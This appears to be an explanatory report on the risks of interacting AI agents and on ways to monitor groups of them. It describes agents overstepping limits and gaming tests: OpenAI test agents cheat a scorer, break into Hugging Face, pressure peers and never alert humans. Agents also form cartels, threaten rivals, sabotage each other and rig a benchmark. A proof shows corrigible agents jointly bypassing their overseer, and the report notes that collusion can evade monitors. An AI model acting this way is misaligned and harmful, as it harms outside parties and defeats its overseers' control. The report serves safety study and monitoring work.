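# Overseeing groups of interacting AI agents, and the risk of concentrated power

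## Why is it not enough to oversee each AI agent separately?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or trading. Most agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with software that turns the model's output into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a cycle in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and an agent often has more than one. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the developer, the firm that deploys the agent and the end user may all have a claim on what it does, and their interests may conflict.

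Suppose that a hospital, a school caterer and a hotel chain each send a purchasing agent to the same online marketplace to buy vegetables, where the growers' pricing agents respond to them. Nobody designed these agents as a team, but a large order from the hotel chain's agent raises the price the hospital's agent is offered a second later. The agents therefore form a collective, which is a group of agents whose actions affect one another. A monitor is a person, program or AI model that watches agents and raises alarms. An overseer is whoever can act on an alarm by stopping, penalising or correcting an agent. The hotel chain can fill both roles for its own agent, but it cannot read the hospital agent's messages or suspend the growers' agents. If prices go wrong because of how all the agents interact, the hotel chain's records will show its own agent working properly.

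Most safety testing still examines one agent at a time. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) could name only two exceptions in the safety reports that developers publish with their models: basic group tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and a simulated market in which agents run rival businesses. Companies rarely linked agents on purpose when Reid and colleagues consulted them in mid-2026, but agents already encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and code, and customers have begun to send their own agents. Groups of agents have also done real damage, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), interactions between agents could plausibly come to outnumber those that involve people, while existing institutions assume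 that oversight at human speed is enough.

### Three ways a group can fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts group failures by whether the agents' goals agree and whether cooperation among them is desirable. Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to act together. In one of the paper's experiments, two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other had learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Either convention works if everybody follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the specialised training.

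Conflict involves agents with different goals. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome where another possible outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. This includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing. In GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues (2024), language models fished a shared lake, grazed a common pasture or managed industrial pollution, and had to limit their use for the resource to last. Even the most advanced models of the time prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. A milder example is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which helps the user but leaves fewer tables for everyone else.

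Collusion is cooperation that harms third parties or defeats oversight. In 2017, German petrol stations began adopting software that set prices using data on competitors, past prices and the weather. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had adapted to one another in a way that kept prices high. This could have happened without any station owner intending it, because a program can learn from results that undercutting a rival is unprofitable.

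The term "uncooperative dynamics" covers miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination should become rarer as agents communicate better, but greater capability can make conflict and collusion worse. The remedies also interfere with each other. Anderson warns that training agents to defer to a group makes large-scale collusion more likely, while training them to withstand exploitation may make them so committed to their own goals that they resist correction.

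Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures:

- information asymmetries, where some agents know what others do not;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours undesirable behaviour;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops;
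- problems of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, meaning goals or abilities that only the group has;
- security weaknesses that arise from the interaction of many agents.

Emergent agency was the most speculative item when they wrote. They knew of no case among advanced agents that posed an obvious risk.

### Why safe members can make an unsafe group

A group of AI agents may behave badly even if each agent behaves well. An economist's model of housing gave reason to suspect this long before such agents existed. Schelling (1971) let members of two groups choose where to live according to the make-up of their own neighbourhood. A mixed city became sharply divided, though no resident need have preferred that. He found "no simple correspondence of individual incentive to collective results". Interviewing the residents one by one would not have revealed the division. Schelling (1978), in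 *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*, argued more generally that how well each person adapts to a social environment is a separate question from how good an environment they create together.

A problem can arise as soon as one AI agent hands work to another. Reid and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in ordinary prose to a booking agent, which assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. That assumption is usually right, and nothing in the message contradicts it, so the agent books the contractor a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

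Ethical limits can be lost in the same way. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single copies of Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, with teams built from the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks asked for a consulting proposal, such as how to raise a regional bank's profits, in a situation that had gotten a real company into trouble with a US regulator. The teams met the business goals better but followed the principles that Anthropic trains the model to follow less closely. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. Single agents refused outright more often, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap that the automated grader measured.

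Judging by the transcripts, a possible cause is that agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics, while a single agent saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics. Some agents on the team objected by email, but the others ignored them and then left them off later messages.

Only some systems show this tendency. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consulting tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05, and it nearly closed in a hospital task too, but it did not change in a task about recommending news articles. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. Better training of individual agents can therefore carry over to the group, but Shen and colleagues had to test the group to find out where it had.

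A different problem arises when every step is harmless by itself. If each buyer's agent in the vegetable market orders an extra week's stock on news of a poor harvest, each order is prudent, but together they empty the market by noon. People can also exploit this. Hammond and colleagues report that two models together completed a harmful coding task 43% of the time, while each succeeded less than 3% of the time alone. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues in which monitoring each agent separately failed to catch harmful tasks spread across several agents.

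Agents also react to one another, and this can undo even their willingness to accept correction. An agent is corrigible if it lets authorised people correct it or shut it down. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that agents that are individually corrigible need not be corrigible as a group. They build on a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) in which a single agent may act at once, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The agent is unsure whether its action would do good, so waiting is useful because a sensible human will approve the action if it is beneficial and stop it if it is harmful.

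Human error reduces the value of waiting for the human's decision. Let the agent's estimate of the benefit follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how erratic the human's choices are. Waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). So an agent does not wait if it is very sure of its estimate or thinks the human's judgement is poor.

Now put two such agents in one firm, each in charge of an advertising campaign, with one marketing manager over both. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 if it runs alone and the other's to lose 0.48, and σ and β both equal 1. The limit is then 0.5, so each agent would wait if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, and the result is the average of the two payoffs weighted accordingly. These are the payoffs the agents expect, agent 1's first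 (switching off is never the best choice here, so the table omits it):

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Both agents expect to do well if both wait for the manager's approval. But an agent that waits leaves the manager free to run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to be harmful. Agent 1 can prevent this by launching without approval, and it expects to do slightly better that way even if agent 2 waits (0.41 against 0.39). If agent 1 launches, agent 2 also expects to do better by launching (0.10 against 0.03). The only stable pair of choices is for both to bypass the manager, though both expect to do worse that way than if both waited.

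The two agents even share a principal and receive the same real payoff, and differ only in what they believe. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes a case with rival principals. Two countries each have a cyber-defence system that would consult its government if it were alone. Together, both systems may act without approval because each expects the other to move first.

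The margins in the advertising example are hundredths of a point, and the model is simplified. The agents choose simultaneously, cannot talk and do not learn from each other's behaviour. Communication might let them settle on waiting. The result also does not show how often real agents would behave this way. Still, corrigibility reliably carries over only under narrow conditions. It does so when the payoffs of the separate actions simply add up. Even a small fixed bonus for acting together can prevent this. An agent that expects a gain of 0.40 is under the limit of 0.5, but a bonus of 0.15 takes it over. Payoffs will rarely simply add up for agents that share a budget, a market or a body of code.

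### Who can see the agents, and who can stop them

The ways to address such failures depend on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs all the agents. If the hotel chain's purchasing agent deals only with the chain's own stock and accounting agents, the chain can read every message, change how the agents hand work to each other and shut the whole system down.

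Under *federated governance*, several organisations accept common rules, as the buyers and growers do when they join the marketplace. Each still governs its own agent. Only the marketplace operator can monitor all the agents, and its powers are limited to those the members have agreed to give it.

In *open environments*, agents meet over public infrastructure and no common authority oversees them. A purchasing agent that searches the open web for growers may deal with an agent whose principal it cannot identify. The sensible default is to distrust the other agent, verify what it can, and limit the damage a bad counterpart could do. Shared standards may develop, but they bind only those who adopt them.

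An organisation can wrongly believe that it controls the whole system in which its agent operates. For example, a firm may build a service agent for human customers. Once a customer sends an agent instead, part of the system is outside the firm's control, and the firm may not notice.

To detect and stop a failure that arises between agents, an overseer must be able to observe the agents together and have authority over all of them. A company already has both powers over its own agents. A marketplace operator has them over its members, and could use its view of everyone's bids to favour its own trading business, or its power to exclude members to punish a critic. No one has both powers across the open web. Proposals to fill this gap go as far as what the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks calls an AI Leviathan, in which many AIs pool their power to restrain any that defect. Greater powers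 to monitor and punish would help such a body stop a dangerous collective, but would also make the body itself harder for anyone else to stop. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), the Roman dictatorship and modern emergency powers are among the more successful attempts to keep an exceptional authority correctable, and even these tended to expand and become normal when any of the conditions that kept them stable weakened.

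## What have real incidents and experiments shown?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, is the best-documented failure of a collective of agents so far. Oversight should have been easy, because OpenAI ran all the agents. A technical report by OpenAI (2026) covers events from May onwards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, focuses on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. METR took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public details.

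### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software that has a known flaw. An agent passes a task by using the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant each to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

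On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

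The attack grew out of an attempt to cheat. Within hours the agents could produce the right answer to any task. But some had read the paper that describes the test, and they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had found the answer. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool this check, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to look for information about it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed days earlier with the answers they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the extra effort did not improve their scores.

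METR looked at the reasoning that 100 agents wrote as they joined during the busiest hour. It used an AI model to sort their reasons and did not check the results in detail. Most agents had several reasons. Nearly all (97) wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 hoped to find a solution or the records of other attempts. Another 66 wanted passwords or computing resources that the group could share. Only 25 acted on an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers.

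Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack took off, over 90% soon took part. METR noticed no free-riding, and some agents gave up their own chance of passing. Agents that coordinated the work recruited others that had little computing budget left, asking them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own task and pressing them when they hesitated.

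Few agents showed restraint. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked on the message board whether it could email a researcher for access to private data, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent vetoed it as manipulation. The agent that vetoed it had itself found the credentials that made it possible to get into Hugging Face. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some reported their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small falsifications, which seem to have been tests of ways to mislead the scorer rather than people.

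This was collusion, because it harmed an outside company and got around the limits OpenAI had set. The agents also miscoordinated. They had rules for claiming a job, pausing shared work and vetoing a plan, but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object. Some also overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause.

OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran without the filters that block cyber-attacks in OpenAI's products, the product instructions to stay within bounds, or the second model that reviews risky actions. Anderson describes this as disabling the monitoring systems, but general security monitoring stayed on and raised alarms. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that responders traced to agents using an earlier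 message board. Staff let the evaluation continue.

A week later, the agents' heavy traffic brought down the system that held this board. Engineers erased the board when they rebuilt the system, but the managers responsible for security did not understand what the agents had been doing. New agents had another board running by 8 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI could watch and stop the agents throughout, but the people with the authority to act did not understand the warnings.

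The missing safeguards might have made a large difference. OpenAI later ran its reviewing model on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. In another preliminary experiment, agents with the product's software and instructions broke into outside systems less than 1% as often as agents with the research settings. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports an incident similar to the July one, in which another group of OpenAI's agents took over a wiki as a message board earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

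### Collusion in other tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller case in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

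Each run was supposed to be separate, but one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts for them to use. Later agents found and used these. The agents cooperated much less than those in the joint projects at OpenAI. Most of the misconduct came from a single agent's long effort, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had no monitor built to watch the evaluation itself, but general security monitoring caught the activity, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

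AISI had set up the task badly, which led some of these agents to believe wrongly that it had no permitted solution. That does not fully explain what they did, since other agents acted the same way with correct instructions. AISI also could not establish how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

Agents can collude without any such pressure. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market where each bought goods at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. An overseer that only read messages would not have detected this.

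Training can make such behaviour more or less likely. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson recounts that after Anthropic introduced new training, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds. Anthropic blamed two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared. This is unusually direct evidence that the training caused the behaviour, although it does not show how much each kind contributed.

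### Conflict and miscoordination

Vending-Bench Arena showed both collusion, in the cartels, and conflict, in the threats against rivals. Anthropic studied conflict more directly in an experiment inspired by something it had seen in real use. It told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language. The copies did not know about each other at the start. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, watching the agents for four hours each time.

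All the models soon assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, kept shutting down each other's programs and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Each of the three agents was trying to finish an ordinary job that the other two made impossible, and none had bad instructions.

The fight ended in a truce in 98% of runs with Mythos 5. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent shut the others out by force or the fight did not end. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in. But the newest models often locked the others out first and negotiated afterwards.

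Agents can also agree to a truce without involving their principals. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents acting for three principals agreed to settle their dispute by testing which programming language ran fastest. The agent assigned to Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up their own users' instructions.

In other experiments by Anthropic, groups of four agents miscoordinated when choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also held private facts that should have changed the decision. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for other models. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, so the groups that chose wrongly had the information they needed but failed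 to use it.

Agents in another experiment had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. They checked for openings up to 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, but the system accepted only 117. This behavior was miscoordination if the agents all wanted the same work done, and conflict if each cared only about its own jobs. A shared schedule would help in either case, but agents with conflicting aims would also need a reason to follow it.

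### Do Anderson's four lessons hold up?

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws four lessons from the incidents at OpenAI and AISI and from a 2025 spying campaign in which a hacking group used Claude agents. He argues that a group of safe agents can still be unsafe, that agents tend to fail together, that rogue groups tend towards more ambitious goals, and that preventing one kind of failure can encourage another.

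Nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which people had removed safeguards, set tasks that were or seemed impossible, or deliberately given agents conflicting orders. AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. The spying campaign and the rise in German petrol prices happened in the real world, but people directed the spying, and the petrol stations used programs much simpler than current agents. The cases are good evidence of what groups of current agents can do, but a weak basis for estimating how often they will do it.

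**Safe members do not guarantee a safe group.** The spying campaign supports this, because the hackers spread harmful work across many agents and Anthropic's monitoring failed to stop it. It is unclear whether the group at OpenAI made its members behave worse. The message board may have drawn agents into an attack they would otherwise have avoided, or brought together agents that were already looking for ways to cheat.

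There is some evidence that the agents influenced one another. The share of agents on the board that took part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of one agent showing that an attack could work. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident. In one example, an agent recognised that it should not harm outside systems and paused, and another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. But, as Anderson points out, agents mostly found the board because they were already trying to cheat. Participation also jumped just as the attack began to look more promising, which would have attracted agents whatever their peers were doing.

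Running the same agents on the same tasks without a board would help separate these explanations. METR could not do this because OpenAI had cut off access to the main model, even for its own researchers. Shen and colleagues' comparison of teams with single agents is better evidence that a group can behave worse than its members, though the effect appeared only in some models.

It is clearer that the board made the agents more capable. METR believes that they reached results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not, partly because some ruined their own runs to gather information for the rest. But groups do not always have this advantage. Anthropic had 45 cooperating agents search software for security flaws and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned part alone. The cooperating agents found 266 flaws and the others found 21, but the cooperating agents processed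 about four times as much text, and about half of the flaws they found were in code that the others had not searched. In the code that both groups searched, they found a similar number of flaws for each unit of text processed.

**Agents tend to fail together.** An agent may behave well in most settings but badly in a particular one, such as a task with no honest solution. If many copies of one model meet that situation, many may go wrong at once. Anthropic found that copies behave very similarly. When 30 agents began to build a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated game that rewards mutual cooperation, all the agents betrayed each other in the same round.

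The incidents suggest that agents don't always behave alike when they work separately. Going by AISI's figures, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, though every run posed the same challenge. Only a small fraction of the agents that OpenAI launched ever used the message board, and the near-unanimity appeared among agents that were in contact.

Anderson also warns that a group of agents could turn suddenly, if a harmful idea spreads from agent to agent or something in a shared workspace triggers every agent there. This risk is more speculative. He cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that the spread of harmful ideas is currently easy to prevent, but he suggests that experiments may not reproduce the kind of idea that would spread in a real group.

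**Rogue groups tend towards more ambitious goals.** This is the most speculative lesson, and Anderson calls the evidence mixed. He argues that an agent with an ambitious goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others. The agents at OpenAI did look for help when they were stuck, but they were stuck because their tasks were impossible, and their only goal was to pass a test.

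He also suggests that goals may drift within a group, because members with more ambitious goals have more reason to spread them. He accepts that this group kept to its modest goal. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and passwords for the group. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. That was a large increase in power, but there is no sign that the group's purpose had changed. About 60% of the joiners that METR studied mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The agent that had organised much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the search there found nothing useful. However, METR did not examine the later intrusion at OpenAI, where any drift would have had the most time to develop.

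Anderson's last reason is that efforts to shut groups down will leave the most persistent ones. He points to the message board that returned after OpenAI erased it. But the agents that built the new board were starting fresh, so no group had survived. Instead, a tendency persisted in the model, which had been in training while the earlier board existed. OpenAI also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run that contributed to this model. That supports Anderson's narrower worry that training could strengthen the habit of forming such groups from one model to the next.

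**Preventing one failure mode can encourage another.** The evidence for this is stronger. OpenAI believes its agents began improvising ways to communicate because it had trained them to delegate work to each other. Training Claude to resist hostile agents seems to have contributed to its threats and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. Mythos 5 was very good at making peace over the shared software, but its instances also left each other accounts in AISI's test. Anderson also expects that rewarding agents for individual contributions would lead them to free-ride and claim false credit, but none of these incidents shows that.

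The trade-offs may not be fixed. Anthropic warns that making agents more sceptical would help them spot a liar but could make them ignore the only agent that has a crucial fact. To test how well agents spot liars, it gave an agent reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Mythos 5 was also the best at using facts that only one member of a group had, so its scepticism did not come from ignoring other agents.

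## What can a monitor learn from agents' actions and messages?

A monitor outside the models can observe only what agents do and write. Using this evidence usually takes four steps. First, someone chooses a baseline, a description of acceptable behaviour. The monitor then measures how far the agents depart from it and raises an alarm if the departure passes a threshold. Finally, someone investigates before anyone intervenes. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring failed at the investigation step.

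### A market with two sellers

Suppose two growers' agents each decide how many crates of lettuce to bring to market. The price is 100 minus the total number of crates, and each crate costs 10 to supply. If the agents bring q₁ and q₂ crates, agent 1 earns q₁(90 − q₁ − q₂), so its best choice is q₁ = (90 − q₂)/2. Each agent's choice is the best response to the other's only when both bring 30 crates. In this competitive baseline, the price is 40 and each agent earns 900.

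If the agents collude fully, they bring 45 crates in total, the number that maximizes their combined profit. Each brings 22.5, the price rises to 55 and each earns 1,012.50. A simple collusion index is (observed price − 40)/15, which is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. A price of 52 scores 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor raises an alarm at any price above 47.50.

Now suppose a frost raises the cost of a crate to 25. Honest competitors bring 25 crates each and the price is 50, which scores 0.67 against the old baseline. This is a false alarm, because at the new cost the competitive price is 50 and the fully collusive price is 62.50, so the score should be 0.

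Even a careful monitor can't avoid this problem without information about costs. If crates cost nothing to supply, two colluding growers would also bring 25 crates each and sell them at 50, so nobody could tell them from the honest growers after the frost using only that day's prices and quantities. Changes in demand can help distinguish the two cases. If costs stay the same and customers become willing to pay 6 more for any given quantity, the price rises by 2 under competition but by 3 under full collusion.

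An auditor can also check whether a seller passed up profit. When both growers bring 22.5 crates, either could earn about 1,139 by switching to 33.75, which is about 127 more than it earns now. That 127 is its regret, the extra amount it could have earned by choosing differently while its rival's choice stayed the same. A grower competing honestly at 30 crates has no regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) bases a test for pricing software on regret. A seller with regret below a set level should pass with high probability, and one whose plausible regret is at least twice that level should fail. The software has to keep extra records for the test, because nobody can observe what would have sold at prices that were never charged.

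This audit also depends on knowing the seller's costs. Experiments in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) suggest that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's cost may miss prices above the competitive level. In the lettuce market, a colluding grower that brings 22.5 crates would appear to have no regret if the auditor believed its cost was 32.50.

### Where to set the threshold and what to inspect

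A monitor's false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. A common way to control this rate is to score many harmless cases and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 1%, score above it. This takes a lot of data, since one false alarm in 80 harmless cases already puts the rate above 1%.

The false alarm rate also holds only while new harmless cases resemble those used to set the threshold. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested a monitor that reads model internals. When they moved it from committee discussions to code reviews without changing its threshold, its false alarm rate was 2.5% instead of the intended 1%. A monitor moved from code reviews to committee discussions had a rate of 4%.

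Investigations take much more work than calculating an index, so an overseer has to ration them. Imagine a marketplace with 1,000 pairs of sellers, 10 of which collude, and an operator that can investigate 50 pairs. If it picks at random, it has only about a 40% chance of finding any colluding pair. If a price index flags 8 of the colluding pairs and 5% of the honest ones, investigating 50 of the roughly 58 flagged pairs would uncover about 7 that collude. The operator should still investigate a few unflagged pairs, because otherwise it will never learn what the index misses. It also has to decide how long to wait, since more data makes the index more reliable but gives colluding sellers more time to do harm.

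### Comparing actions with conversation

Competition is the natural baseline for judging agents' behavior in a market, while the baseline for agents on the same team can be their shared goal. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that tests whether some members of a team pursue a different goal together.

The framework describes each task as a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Each problem consists of a set of agents, the decisions each agent controls, the options for each decision, and a rule that scores every combination of choices for the group as a whole. In one task, agents divide up software jobs, and each claims one job or none. The score goes up for each job claimed, especially urgent ones. Each claim also carries a penalty that depends on the agent's skills and free time, and there is a further penalty when two agents claim the same job.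 Other tasks involve scheduling meetings or moving patients and supplies around hospitals. The agents talk for several rounds and then act.

Because the scoring rule is explicit, an auditor can calculate what other choices would have achieved without running the agents again. Nakamura and colleagues use this in two ways:

- **Overall regret** is the gap between the best score the group could have reached and the score it did reach.
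- **Coalition advantage** compares suspected colluders with everyone else. For each agent, the auditor calculates how much more it could have gained by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. The advantage is the average for outsiders minus the average for the coalition. If outsiders fell 4 points short of their best on average and coalition members fell 1 point short, the advantage is 3.

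Separately, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read the conversations and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.

In the hospital task, a monitor that measured only overall regret would detect a coalition sabotaging the group but miss one favouring itself. Nakamura and colleagues told coalitions that included the agent controlling supplies to favour themselves without hurting the group's result. The coalitions usually gained an advantage, but overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as in ordinary runs. When the researchers told such coalitions to damage the group even at their own expense, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30.

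The main experiment tested whether agents would collude without being told to. Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents on a team a private channel, with no hint that they should use it against the others. They tested each of 19 models on the same tasks with and without the channel. The average rating for collusive conversation was 0.51 points higher with the channel (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there was no reliable change in what the agents gained.

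The paper reports that 11 of the 19 models colluded in their actions, based on a rise in their coalition advantage. However, about half of the models would show a rise by chance if the channel had no effect. A longer test of GPT-4.1 mini found a significant gain, but Nakamura and colleagues picked that model because it had already shown a large gain.

"Collusion" may be too strong a word even for the conversations. In one private message quoted as an example in the paper, an agent claims a job, suggests one for its partner and says they should avoid duplicates, which could be ordinary teamwork. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more opportunity to talk. The AI judge is a smaller problem, since it agreed with three human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, although the comparison used only 36 conversations.

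Agents instructed to favour their coalition were easier to catch. With these instructions, coalition advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models, and the conversation rating also rose by at least a point for 15. But the models with the most suspicious conversations did not gain the most. Some agents, such as those running on Kimi K2, colluded only "on paper". They planned to help each other but did not take the better options available to them, even when they could choose first.

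In other settings, agents do carry out their plans to collude. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes a bluffing game in which some players accepted a secret channel. Nearly three-quarters of their secret messages contained pacts not to challenge each other, and the colluders' challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%. A plan to collude is therefore a good reason to examine what agents do next, but it does not show that they carried it out.

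An overseer with access to agents' private messages can find them very useful to read. Nakamura and colleagues had a monitor read a coalition's private channel and report any collusion to the whole team. Average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 across 40 paired runs.

The biggest obstacle to using Colosseum on real systems is that the auditor has to know which agents might be colluding. Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs, so a monitor that tested every pair with a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 12 honest pairs. Colosseum's tasks also have only one round of actions and a known scoring rule, while real work often involves more than one round and has no known scoring rule.

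### When messages reveal little

Colluding agents may say nothing suspicious where a monitor can read it. Mohsin and Rahman had groups of three to eight agents discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between a fair option and a worse one. Some agents had secret instructions to steer the group towards the worse option. In 57% of 1,000 attempts, none of these agents publicly argued for the worse option before the vote.

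To see how much the public discussion could reveal, Mohsin and Rahman built a program that was given the option every agent had argued for in every round. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught only 5% of attempts in the committee discussions and 36% in a similar task about approving code. A language model that read the committee discussions caught 25% of attempts at the same false alarm rate, perhaps by picking up on tone or hesitation. This contradicts Mohsin and Rahman's treatment of the program's results as a ceiling for any monitor that reads the public record.

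Collusion is much easier to detect after the votes are cast. A common measure of a monitor is the probability that it gives a random case of collusion a higher score than a random harmless case; guessing scores 0.5. Two language models scored 0.97 on this measure when they saw the votes, but only 0.67 beforehand. Testing a monitor on finished episodes can therefore greatly overstate how well it would prevent harm.

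The silent attempts were also the least dangerous, because colluders usually had to argue publicly for the worse option to win. Only 19% of the successful attempts involved no such argument. Mohsin and Rahman also examined episodes from another study in which agents had begun to collude openly without being told to, and a simple word-counting program scored 0.89.

### Statistical tests for coordination

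When messages are missing or uninformative, a monitor can look for patterns in actions. One approach is to look for players who benefit from each other's play, whatever form the cooperation takes. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* applied this approach to poker in 2013, and coalition advantage follows the same principle.

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, looked instead at how closely the actions themselves are related. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about another's. For actions X and Y, it is

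I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions. If two players choose rock, paper or scissors at random and independently, their mutual information is 0. If they choose at random but always match, it is about 1.58 bits, because one player's move completely reveals the other's. Bonjour and colleagues found that this was a good indicator of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, where it picked up different degrees of collusion, and they extended the method to poker.

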